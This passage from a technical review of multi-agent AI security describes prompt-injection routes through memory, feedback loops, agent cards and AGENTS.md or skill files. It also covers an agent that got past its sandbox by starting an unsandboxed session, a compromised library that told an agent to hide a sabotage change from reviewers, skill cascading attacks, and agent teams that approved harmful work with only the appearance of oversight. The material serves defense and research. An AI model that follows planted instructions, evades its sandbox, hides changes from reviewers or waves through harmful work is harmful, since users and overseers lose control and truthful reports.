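*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a team of six agents. Attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks through the user's input. Successful orchestrator attacks also did the most damage, because one compromised agent then affected all the others.

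### How the connections matter

Trail of Bits built pajaMAS, a set of demonstrations that start with a small team of agents and change how they connect. The team has an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code. In the basic attack, a web page causes the browsing agent to pass malicious code to the code-running agent. The demonstrations show what each extra connection allows, but they don't include success rates.

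In one scenario, the browsing agent has a memory for the user's preferences. A hostile page stores a false preference that whenever the agent sees code on a website, it should pass it to the code-running agent without asking. Nothing else happens until the user asks about a second page, which contains code. The browsing agent then passes the code on, and the team runs it. An investigator who looked only at the second visit would see what looks like an agent following its user's stated wishes. Trail of Bits suggests restricting memory to a fixed set of values, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather agent. This is very safe, but it removes most of the reasons for giving an agent a memory.

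Another demonstration uses a loop. The code-running agent can create web pages, and the browsing agent can visit them:

1. The user asks for a summary of a page that contains code. The browsing agent passes the code on.
2. The code starts a small web server on the user's machine with a new page on it. A comment in the code tells the code-running agent to send the browsing agent there.
3. The new page stores the false preference about running code.
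4. From then on, the team runs any code it comes across on the web.

The attacker supplied one page, and the agents in the team produced the rest of the attack. The code-running agent could not have sent anything back to the browsing agent without the loop. Feedback also caused problems in McCullough's systems. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding loops where possible and controlling those that remain.

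The "lethal trifecta" can also span several agents. In a third demonstration, the browsing agent had hostile text and medical records in its context but used the code-running agent to send data out. It wrote the records into unfinished code and asked the other agent to run it. Sandboxing the code would protect the computer but not the records.

In a fourth, the browsing agent used a second model to screen web pages for attacks. The attacker put the instructions in the link, after the # sign that normally marks a place on a page. The screening didn't cover links, so the attack got through. Trail of Bits concludes that a check at one agent is easy to bypass and that checks belong in the software that passes messages between agents. That software could label each input with its source, add to the label as the input moves through the team, and block certain routes, such as from a web page to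 the code-running agent. Blocking that route would have stopped the basic attack, but it would also prevent a user from having the team try out example code from an online tutorial.

### Agents that recruit each other

These were demonstrations on small teams, but a widely used commercial product has a similar weakness. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. The security company AppOmni found that the default settings on ServiceNow's Now Assist platform put agents in the same team and let them discover one another and work together. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, a compromised agent with few privileges could recruit one with more. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker could use this to copy confidential data, change records and gain further privileges.

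AppOmni says the attack can work even with the product's protection features turned on. Its researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default options. The remedies are also settings. They have a person supervise what agents do, prevent agents from overriding that supervision, and put agents with different duties in separate teams. Each reduces the automatic cooperation that the defaults provide. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents.

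Agents from different companies usually connect through a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a hostile agent that hides instructions in the card it publishes. Another agent's model reads those instructions when it chooses which agent to delegate to. This is tool poisoning with an agent in place of the tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what a hostile agent can do after it receives a task. Unlike a tool description, which is fixed text, an agent can hold a conversation, see which requests the other agent accepts and gradually build trust. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and expects the same problem in any protocol that retains earlier messages. It recommends signed cards and human approval for critical actions.

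### One faulty member

A team can also go wrong without an attacker, as the Internet did when AS7007's router malfunctioned. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team unreliable without telling the other agents. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. They tested six teams built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and scored each team's work from 0 to 100.

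| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to what the higher-level agent receives. In one of these teams, a third agent judges a debate between two others, so it can compare the faulty answer with a second one, while the next agent in a linear team has only the work it was given. The size of the gap between the structures is less certain than their ranking. One linear team and one flat team only wrote code, the task that suffered most from errors (22.6 points, against 4.7 for translation), which may have made those structures look worse.

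The hierarchical result also depends on which agent is faulty. In the main experiment, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem solver, never the judge. When Huang and colleagues tested two other teams, faulty agents that assign work did more harm than faulty agents that carry it out. MetaGPT, for example, scored 22.0 on coding with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

### How one error reaches everyone

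Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how far a single false claim spreads. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in each of six frameworks, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including those assigned to review the others' work. This is close to a worst case, because the error started in the instructions, which models are trained to trust.

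The study models the spread in the way epidemiologists model an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. Let *β* be the chance that one colleague who holds the claim passes it on in a round, and *δ* the chance that an agent drops it. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *βs*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every colleague *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it newly picks the claim up from at least one colleague.

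For teams in which all agents talk to each other, the best fit to the experiments was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. An agent that hears the claim from one teammate therefore adopts it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from three adopts it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). Repetition makes the claim more convincing even if all three teammates got it from the same source and so add no new evidence.

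In such a team, a new error spreads at first if *β* times the number of colleagues each agent listens to exceeds *δ*. With four agents, each listens to three others, so the product is 0.37 × 3 = 1.11. Since *δ* is a probability and can't exceed 1, the model predicts that the error would spread even if every agent forgot it after each round, because the agents would keep reminding each other.

In teams with a central agent, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In Xie and colleagues' tests of two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent in both. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This fits Huang and colleagues' results. The central agent can contain a worker's mistake, but no other agent is in a similar position to contain the central agent's mistakes.

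Xie and colleagues' remedy checks the messages between agents without changing how the agents are connected. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictory claims to the sender, and it can look up uncertain ones or pass them on with a warning. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The strictest setting checks every uncertain claim, which takes more searches and model calls. The setting that uses the fewest relies on the receiving agents to heed the warning.

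### When a second agent helps

People often add a second agent as a safeguard, reasoning that two are less likely to make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues' teams caught many errors, but mainly obvious ones. When one agent made a glaring mistake, another asked for a correction, and the new version sometimes also fixed older bugs that no agent had mentioned. Some teams therefore did better with inserted errors than without them. In three teams, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the errors became hard to miss.

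The agents were more likely to accept subtle errors, especially ones with a reassuring label. In one example, they noticed a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six teams.

Claims of authority work in the same way. When Xie and colleagues attacked LangChain teams with a false claim alone, it affected the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. Adding a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" raised the rate to between 85% and 97%. In CrewAI teams, the rate rose less, from at most 3.3% to between 32% and 52%.

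So a second agent is most useful when it can check a claim without relying on the message that contains it. The debate judge had a competing answer. One of the linear teams ran its code through a compiler, and syntax errors hardly affected that team. An agent that has only the message can judge only how plausible the claim sounds, and its approval then makes the claim sound more plausible to the next agent. The fake security error also gained plausibility this way, because the orchestrator received it from an agent that had tried to open the file.

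Huang and colleagues got good results by telling every agent to challenge the work it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. A faulty member had cut one linear team's coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. The inspector has to read every message, so a team that exchanges many messages will need many extra model calls. The inspector would also be a central agent whose own mistakes nobody catches.

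### A problem that belongs to nobody

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams and single agents the same tasks, which set a business goal against an ethical one. Unlike in the experiments so far, no one planted an error. Teams built on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones than the same model working alone.

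The transcripts suggest why. In simulated consulting firms, agents with narrow tasks ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal left the concerns out. In software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced news-ranking program but still approved a colleague's plan that promoted as much misinformation as possible. Shen and colleagues write that a reviewer can create "the appearance of oversight without its substance". With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting and medical tasks but didn't shrink in the news task.

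*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with five Claude models. In its medical task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 have sepsis, a program that stays within the budget misses at least half of the cases.

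A single agent built the whole program. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a news recommendation task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so better models don't always make worse teams. Testing a model alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't show how a team will behave.

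Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the medical gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average across the models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 points more cases than the team's. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of it, compared with only 16% in the news task. These figures are statistical associations, because the researchers observed the behaviours and didn't assign them.

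A coder that stays within its own module is following its instructions, and agents that change whatever they like can also cause harm. Components are easy to combine partly because each one can work without knowing about the others. In these teams, that meant each module could be written competently without anyone checking what the modules did together.

Reviews by separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did making all eight coders responsible for safety. A group chat helped with some models. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder its safety lead, with the power to change any file. In the medical task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent told to take responsibility for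 safety. In the news task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams, with no attacker and no planted errors. The safety lead in these teams has an overview that the other coders lack, and it needs broad authority to act on what it finds. An attacker who misled it with a false test report could use that authority to change any part of the program.

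## Skills and instruction files

The most dependable remedy for Srinivasan and colleagues' agent teams was a safety specification that the coding agents read and followed. Developers direct ordinary agents in much the same way, with instruction files, many of them written by strangers. A hostile file is hard to recognise because all such files are meant to give the model instructions. For example, a request to install a program or change a setting looks normal in a guide for programmers.

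### Components made of prose

A skill is a folder that prepares an agent for one kind of task, such as reviewing prescriptions. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, divide it into five parts:

- A short description, which is always in the model's context so that the model can tell when the skill applies.
- The instructions, which enter the context only when the model chooses the skill.
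- Scripts that the model can run.
- Reference documents, which the model opens if it needs them.
- Other files that the instructions or scripts use, such as templates.

Project files are simpler. AGENTS.md is a plain-text file in a project's folder with guidance for coding agents, such as how to run the project's tests. The agent reads it before doing any work. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, contributed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to *The OWASP MCP Top 10 and Codex CLI* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code has an equivalent, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md, according to Cornelißen's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

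Both kinds of file are extremely composable. Anyone who can explain a task can write one, and the same text works in several agents because the model makes up for the differences between them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills collected on 31 May 2026 from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. About 80% consisted of a single document, and only 10% included any code files.

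A conventional software library does nothing until a program calls it. A skill's description is in the context from the moment someone installs it, and the skill's output stays there after it runs. Zhu and colleagues express this as

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ ⊕ output(*M*, *S*, *W*ₜ),

where *W*ₜ is the context at step *t*, *M* is the model, *S* is the skill it uses, and ⊕ appends the output to the context. The model reads *W*ₜ₊₁ to choose its next skill and then to carry it out, so one skill can influence both which skill comes next and what that skill does.

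A skill may also influence an agent long after it is installed. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes a recurring pattern in which hostile content enters through one component and takes effect later through another.

### A file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

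The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, built a web page to demonstrate one possible route. They then ran the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. The attack on Codex had six steps:

1. The user visits the page, and the browser saves a file named AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder.
2. Later, the user starts Codex in that folder, perhaps to tidy it, and gives it any task.
3. Codex reads the file, which looks like a long set of engineering guidelines. A passage near the end presents the installation of some "project tools" as preparation for the task.
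4. Codex registers a new MCP server in its settings for the whole computer. The command that is supposed to start the server installs the malicious package.
5. Codex's sandbox blocks network access, so Codex starts a second session with the sandbox and approval requests switched off. The package installs.
6. Every later Codex session loads the new entry and runs its command, whatever project the user opens.

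Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install a package. All the figures come from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

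Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking and only showed a notification, while Brave asked first. About half of Forever Security's customers had someone running a coding agent in Downloads. The route is therefore plausible, but there is no evidence that the real attacker used it. It's unclear how much damage the real file would have done, because the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the file started the installation with a program found only on Macs.

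### Trusting a folder

Codex has protections against this kind of attack. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that usually confines the agent to its current folder, no network access by default, and rules for when the agent must ask the user before acting. Codex also follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders. But Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust also covers any file that arrives later. A rug pull also exploits the difference between what a user approved and what the agent reads.

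The sandbox blocked the installation at first. David reports that the file contained the instruction to start a session without the sandbox, while Cornelißen quotes Forever Security calling the setting "a flag the model wrote itself". Either way, a sandbox offers little protection if the agent inside can start another agent outside it.

The new MCP entry made the attack permanent. MCP's security policy assumes that the user chose to start each local server, but here the agent wrote the launch command using the user's authority. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* makes a similar assumption about hooks, which are commands that Codex runs automatically at set moments. Hooks in a project's settings run only if the user trusts the project, but hooks in the user's own settings run either way. This protects users from a hostile project unless the agent follows the project's instructions and edits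 the user's settings.

Deleting the planted file doesn't end the attack. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) advises users to remove the changed settings by hand and replace any login tokens the agent could have leaked.

### Claude Code and the vendors' position

The customer's file targeted Codex, so Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code. It contained instructions for the agent to change a setting so that its requests would go through a supposed company gateway, which was really the researchers' server. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to pose as the user to Anthropic's real service. In the next session, their server could answer in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run.

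Claude Code normally asks for approval before such a change and often refuses, but it made the change in about half of the attempts. According to Cornelißen, the researchers got it to run code within the same session about a fifth of the time. They found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex, but the two attacks were too different to measure the gap by comparing percentages.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security says there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. It compares this to a browser displaying a phishing page, though browser makers eventually added warnings about such pages. Operating systems also ask before running a program from the Internet, which they can recognize because browsers usually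 mark downloaded files. A coding agent could look for the same mark and ask before following a downloaded instruction file, but users would then face an extra question whenever they downloaded a legitimate project.

That check wouldn't catch a file written by software already on the computer. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with a compromised library for the programming language Go. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the user's programs and to leave the change out of the summary for reviewers. Comments in the code were meant to mislead the agent that wrote the summary.

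OpenAI concluded that this was not significantly riskier than an ordinary compromised library, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. That is mostly fair, because a malicious library can already run code and could have caused the delay itself. But the agent put the delay in the company's own source code, where it would remain after someone removed the library.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

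An attacker who publishes a skill doesn't need to plant a file, because users install it themselves. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 of 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or 12%, were malicious. Koi later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some of the skills tricked users into installing malware. Others contained disguised commands, stole passwords and login keys, or opened a reverse shell for the attacker. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn AI coding agents can be manipulated through hidden skill files* reports that the security company Snyk separately confirmed 76 malicious payloads in skill repositories.

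ClawHub now checks a skill before listing it. Three scanners examine the skill, then a language model uses their results and other information to judge whether the skill is clean, suspicious or malicious. In the May snapshot, the verdict was suspicious for 25,504 skills (37.8%) and malicious for 206 (0.3%). The 206 were still among the latest public versions, so a malicious verdict doesn't necessarily remove a skill. Removing a listing also doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. Earlier research cited by Koc and colleagues found similar problems in older marketplaces, where some infringing browser extensions remained available after their discovery and people could still download malicious Python packages from mirror sites.

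### Three scanners, three sets of suspects

The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known malicious ones. A static analyser searches the text and code for dangerous patterns, such as commands that read passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model, checks what the instructions tell an agent to do and how much authority the skill needs.

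The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. All three agreed on only 468 (0.69% of the total), and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. A marketplace that required two scanners to agree before blocking a skill would therefore allow more than four-fifths of the flagged skills.

VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict (72.8%), and SkillSpector flagged 14 (6.8%). SkillSpector flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 skills with a suspicious verdict (75.3%). Koc and colleagues conclude that antivirus engines detect hostile code, while SkillSpector detects risky instructions. A SkillSpector flag often means only that a skill could do a lot of damage, which is true of many useful skills. Blocking just the 19,209 suspicious skills that SkillSpector flagged would remove 28% of the marketplace.

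These percentages don't show how accurate the scanners are. The model had seen the scanners' results when it gave its verdicts, so VirusTotal may look good at finding malicious skills partly because the model relied on it. Koc and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, treat the verdicts as provisional and plan to have people check some of them. Until then, nobody can estimate how many malicious skills all three scanners missed.

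A language model that explains what a file does can catch malicious files that antivirus engines miss. Google Cloud describes a settings file in a folder presented as a coding challenge. Opening the folder in a code editor made the computer download and run hidden code. Antivirus engines did not detect the file for several days, but VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses such a model, flagged it, and an analyst confirmed that it was malicious. The file was plain text, but it contained a specific command that could only be harmful. Advice to a model is harder to judge because its effect depends on the task and on what else the model has read.

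### Edits that are harmful only together

Zhu and colleagues used this dependence to build what they call a skill cascading attack. Their main example is a set of skills that reviews prescriptions for a doctor whose patient has recently stopped taking a drug that interacts dangerously with a new one.

1. The skill that extracts the patient's history gives less prominence to recently discontinued drugs.
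2. The skill that checks for interactions lowers the severity of any that involve those drugs.
3. The skill that writes the summary leaves out low-priority alerts.

The doctor never receives the warning. Each edit can be defended on clinical grounds, and many real summaries do leave out minor alerts. But undoing any one of the three edits would restore the warning.

The formal definition has three conditions. Each edited skill must pass a security scanner by itself. Let *A*\* be the agent with all the edits, *A*\*₋ᵢ the same agent with edit *i* undone, and *q* a realistic request from a user. If *h* measures the harm in the agent's output from 0 to 1, then

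*h*(*A*\*(*q*)) > *τ*, and *h*(*A*\*₋ᵢ(*q*)) ≤ *ε* for every *i*,

where *τ* is the threshold for harm and *ε* is much smaller. All the edits together cause harm, and removing any one of them prevents it.

In the prescription example, each skill builds on the output of the one before. In another version of the attack, the skills work independently and the harm appears only when their outputs are combined in one document. For example, three skills might separately add patients' birth dates, postcodes and occupations to an anonymous report, and a reader could use these details together to identify the patients.

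The attacker has to control every edited skill, and can do this by offering them as a set, because many users install a whole set of skills from one publisher with a single approval.

### How the researchers built and tested the attacks

Zhu and colleagues automated the work with five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first searched ClawHub for skills that people would plausibly use together. The second edited them and had to give a legitimate reason for every change. The third inspected each edited skill with a scanner called Skill-Vetter, without seeing the other skills or the plan. The fourth wrote user requests and ran them in a sandbox, and the fifth decided whether the attack had worked. Failed attempts went back for revision. Three human experts then checked the results and kept only the cases they all agreed on.

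This produced 213 attacks in ten fields, each using 3.25 skills on average. The researchers ran each attack three times on every combination of eight models and three agents (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex).

| Model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.6% |
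| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3 72B | 97.1% |
| All models | 89.4% |

The choice of agent changed a model's rate by less than six percentage points. As in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool poisoning, the model mattered more than the software around it.

The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked in the sandbox, so the 89.4% measures how reliably a working attack succeeds again, often with a different model, and not how often an attempt to build one succeeds. The test did not include Fable 5 or other newer models. Their resistance to prompt injection might help less here than against a poisoned tool, because no single step contains an obviously hostile instruction. The user installed the skills for the model to follow, and "leave out low-priority alerts" is a reasonable instruction for a skill to contain.

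### Reviewing one component at a time

Each edited skill passed inspection on its own, as the definition requires, just as each of McCullough's systems was secure on its own. Reviewing each skill more carefully would help only if the reviewer rejected even well-justified edits, which would also block many honest improvements.

The alternative is to review skills in combination, but ClawHub's 67,453 skills form about 2.3 billion pairs and 51 trillion groups of three, far too many to review. A user with 20 skills has only 1,140 groups of three, so the check makes more sense on the user's own computer, where the installed skills are known. A marketplace could still examine all of one publisher's skills together, because the attacker has to control all the edited skills. To evade that check, the attacker would have to publish under several names and persuade the same user to install skills from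 each.

But reading the skills together may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues report that their attacks also evaded scanners that check several skills at once and defences that monitor the agent while it runs.

Testing the final result seems more promising. A hospital could run the prescription skills on the record of an invented patient whose drugs are known to interact dangerously, then check whether the warning reaches the summary. The hospital would not need to work out which skill was responsible, and the test would also catch honest mistakes. But it would find only the failures someone had thought to test for, so an attacker could avoid detection by limiting the edits to a few uncommon drugs.

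### What carries over from packages and browser extensions

Like skills, software packages and browser extensions let people add a stranger's work to their own computers. Their main safeguards are review, version pinning, signing and permissions, but these have often not been tested for agents. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack on agents, but only 278 of them (42%) included a direct test.

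Version pinning, which Invariant Labs proposed for tool descriptions, is the defense that best carries over to skills and instruction files. A programmer pins a package by recording its exact version, and the installer then accepts no other. The same method works for a skill or an AGENTS.md because both are files. An agent that followed only files the user had approved would have ignored the file in the Downloads folder and the file that NVIDIA's compromised library wrote. The drawback is again the number of approvals, because programmers often edit their own AGENTS.md files and each change would need approval.

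Even if a skill's text is pinned, the agent's behaviour can change. The same edited skills caused harm in 76.5% of runs with Opus 4.6 and 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B, so a user who switches models may get different behaviour from an unchanged skill. The skill may also send the agent to a web page, which the page's author can rewrite at any time. Amazon's Alexa voice assistant had a similar weakness. A study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which Koc and colleagues cite, found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

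ClawHub plans to sign skills but had not started when Koc and colleagues wrote. Signing would reveal tampering with an honest publisher's files, unless the intruder had the publisher's key. It would not stop a cascading attack, because the attacker can properly sign all the edited skills.

Permissions are the hardest safeguard to transfer from browser extensions to skills. A browser can prevent an extension from reading a website because it can tell which extension is making the request. An agent's host can restrict a skill's scripts in the same way, but most skills have no scripts. If the model reads three skills' instructions and then calls a tool, the call results from everything in its context, so the host can't reliably attribute the call to one skill.

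The host could instead limit the whole session to actions that every loaded skill is allowed to take. If one skill may read medical records but not send email, and another may send email but not read records, an agent with both loaded could do neither. This would prevent a hostile skill from using another's permissions, but it would also prevent many of the combinations that people install skills for. It also would not protect the patient in Zhu and colleagues' example, because those skills need only permission to read the patient's record and write a summary.

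## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data away from the plan

An agent would be safer if it could take only the actions that every one of its skills is allowed to take, but it couldn't do much of what people install skills for. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use all its tools together, but the model that chooses the tool calls never reads what the tools return. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", though these capabilities are tags on data and looser than Hardy's unforgeable references.

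### One request, step by step

CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. A planner reads the user's request and writes a program. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a user says "send the report to the address in Bob's note", and the note is in a shared folder that other people can edit. Following a similar example from Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planner might write:

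```
note = read_file("bob-note.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", note, EmailAddress)
report = read_file("report.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

1. The planner writes the whole program before anything opens the note.
2. The interpreter opens the note and tags the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the note and returns one value, which must have the form of an email address. The address came from the note, so the interpreter gives it the note's tags.
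4. The interpreter opens the report and tags it in the same way.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter consults a policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, this is a small function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose someone adds an instruction to the note telling the agent to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger. As with the board minutes, the plan has no step for this. The instruction may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return an email address, so the attack fails even without a policy.

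A false address is harder to stop. If an attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, the program still runs as written and sends them the report. The CaMeL paper used a similar case to show that two models aren't enough, and Willison accepts that the 2023 design had this flaw. Kim and colleagues classify such attacks separately from prompt injection because the attacker supplies a false value rather than an instruction.

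Only a policy can stop the email from being sent. The table shows what would happen under a policy that allows email to the user's contacts and requires the user's approval for any other recipient.

| What the note contains | CaMeL without a policy | CaMeL with the contacts policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's real address | Bob gets the report | Bob gets it, after the user's approval if Bob isn't a contact |
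| Bob's address and an order to forward the mailbox | Bob gets the report and the mailbox stays private | The same, with approval if Bob isn't a contact |
| An attacker's address | The attacker gets the report | The user has to decide |
| The address of another contact | The wrong person gets the report | The wrong person gets the report |

In the third case, the user may not be able to make a good decision, because someone who asks an agent to look up Bob's address probably doesn't know it.

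### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request, *E* the descriptions of the available tools, and *P*(*u*, *E*) the planner's program. In simplified form, the guarantee is

calls(*P*(*u*, *E*), *d*) ∈ paths(*P*(*u*, *E*)) for every *d*,

where *d* is any untrusted data the tools return. The agent's tool calls always follow one of the paths through a program that depends only on *u* and *E*. Untrusted data can affect which path the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

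How much this protects the user depends on the program. If it sends the report when Bob's note contains the word "approved", anyone who can edit the note can trigger the email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL without policies. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. An attacker who controlled the file's contents could then choose any of those tools, even though the agent kept to its plan.

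CaMeL's guarantee also depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy, because the planner has to read them. Separating the plan from the data would not have stopped the trivia tool that redirected WhatsApp messages, because the hostile text was in the tool's description, but a policy on recipients could have. Skills and project files pose the same problem if the planner reads them as instructions.

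The second part of the guarantee is that the interpreter enforces the policies at every call. This is only as reliable as the tags, and CaMeL has no formal proof that its tags are right. Garby and colleagues found several leaks. One works roughly like this:

```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > 10000: poor = False
if poor: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

The balance is secret. If it is high, the third line changes `poor`, and CaMeL tags that variable as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so CaMeL never tags `rich`. It treats `rich` as public and allows the email, which reveals that the balance is above 10,000.

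An outsider can't write the program, so this leak would need a plan that happened to allow it. It seems easier to run into another flaw, in which CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. Both are mistakes in one implementation that its developers could fix, but they show how hard it is to track data correctly through a general-purpose programming language.

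### Keeping the separation between agents

In boundary laundering, one CaMeL agent's untrusted data becomes another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of teams where one agent calls others as tools. If any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass on results in the usual ways, some request will carry that data into an agent's instructions.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, changes the interface between agents. A request now consists of an instruction in plain language and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads only the instruction. The program it writes can use the values by name, and the values keep their tags. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator has to write "send the summary to Julie" and attach the summary separately.

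Across the five models tested, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of professional tasks, switching to multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For this to work, the interface has to keep instructions and data apart, which it can't do if it gives agents only a single text field.

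### Results on AgentDojo

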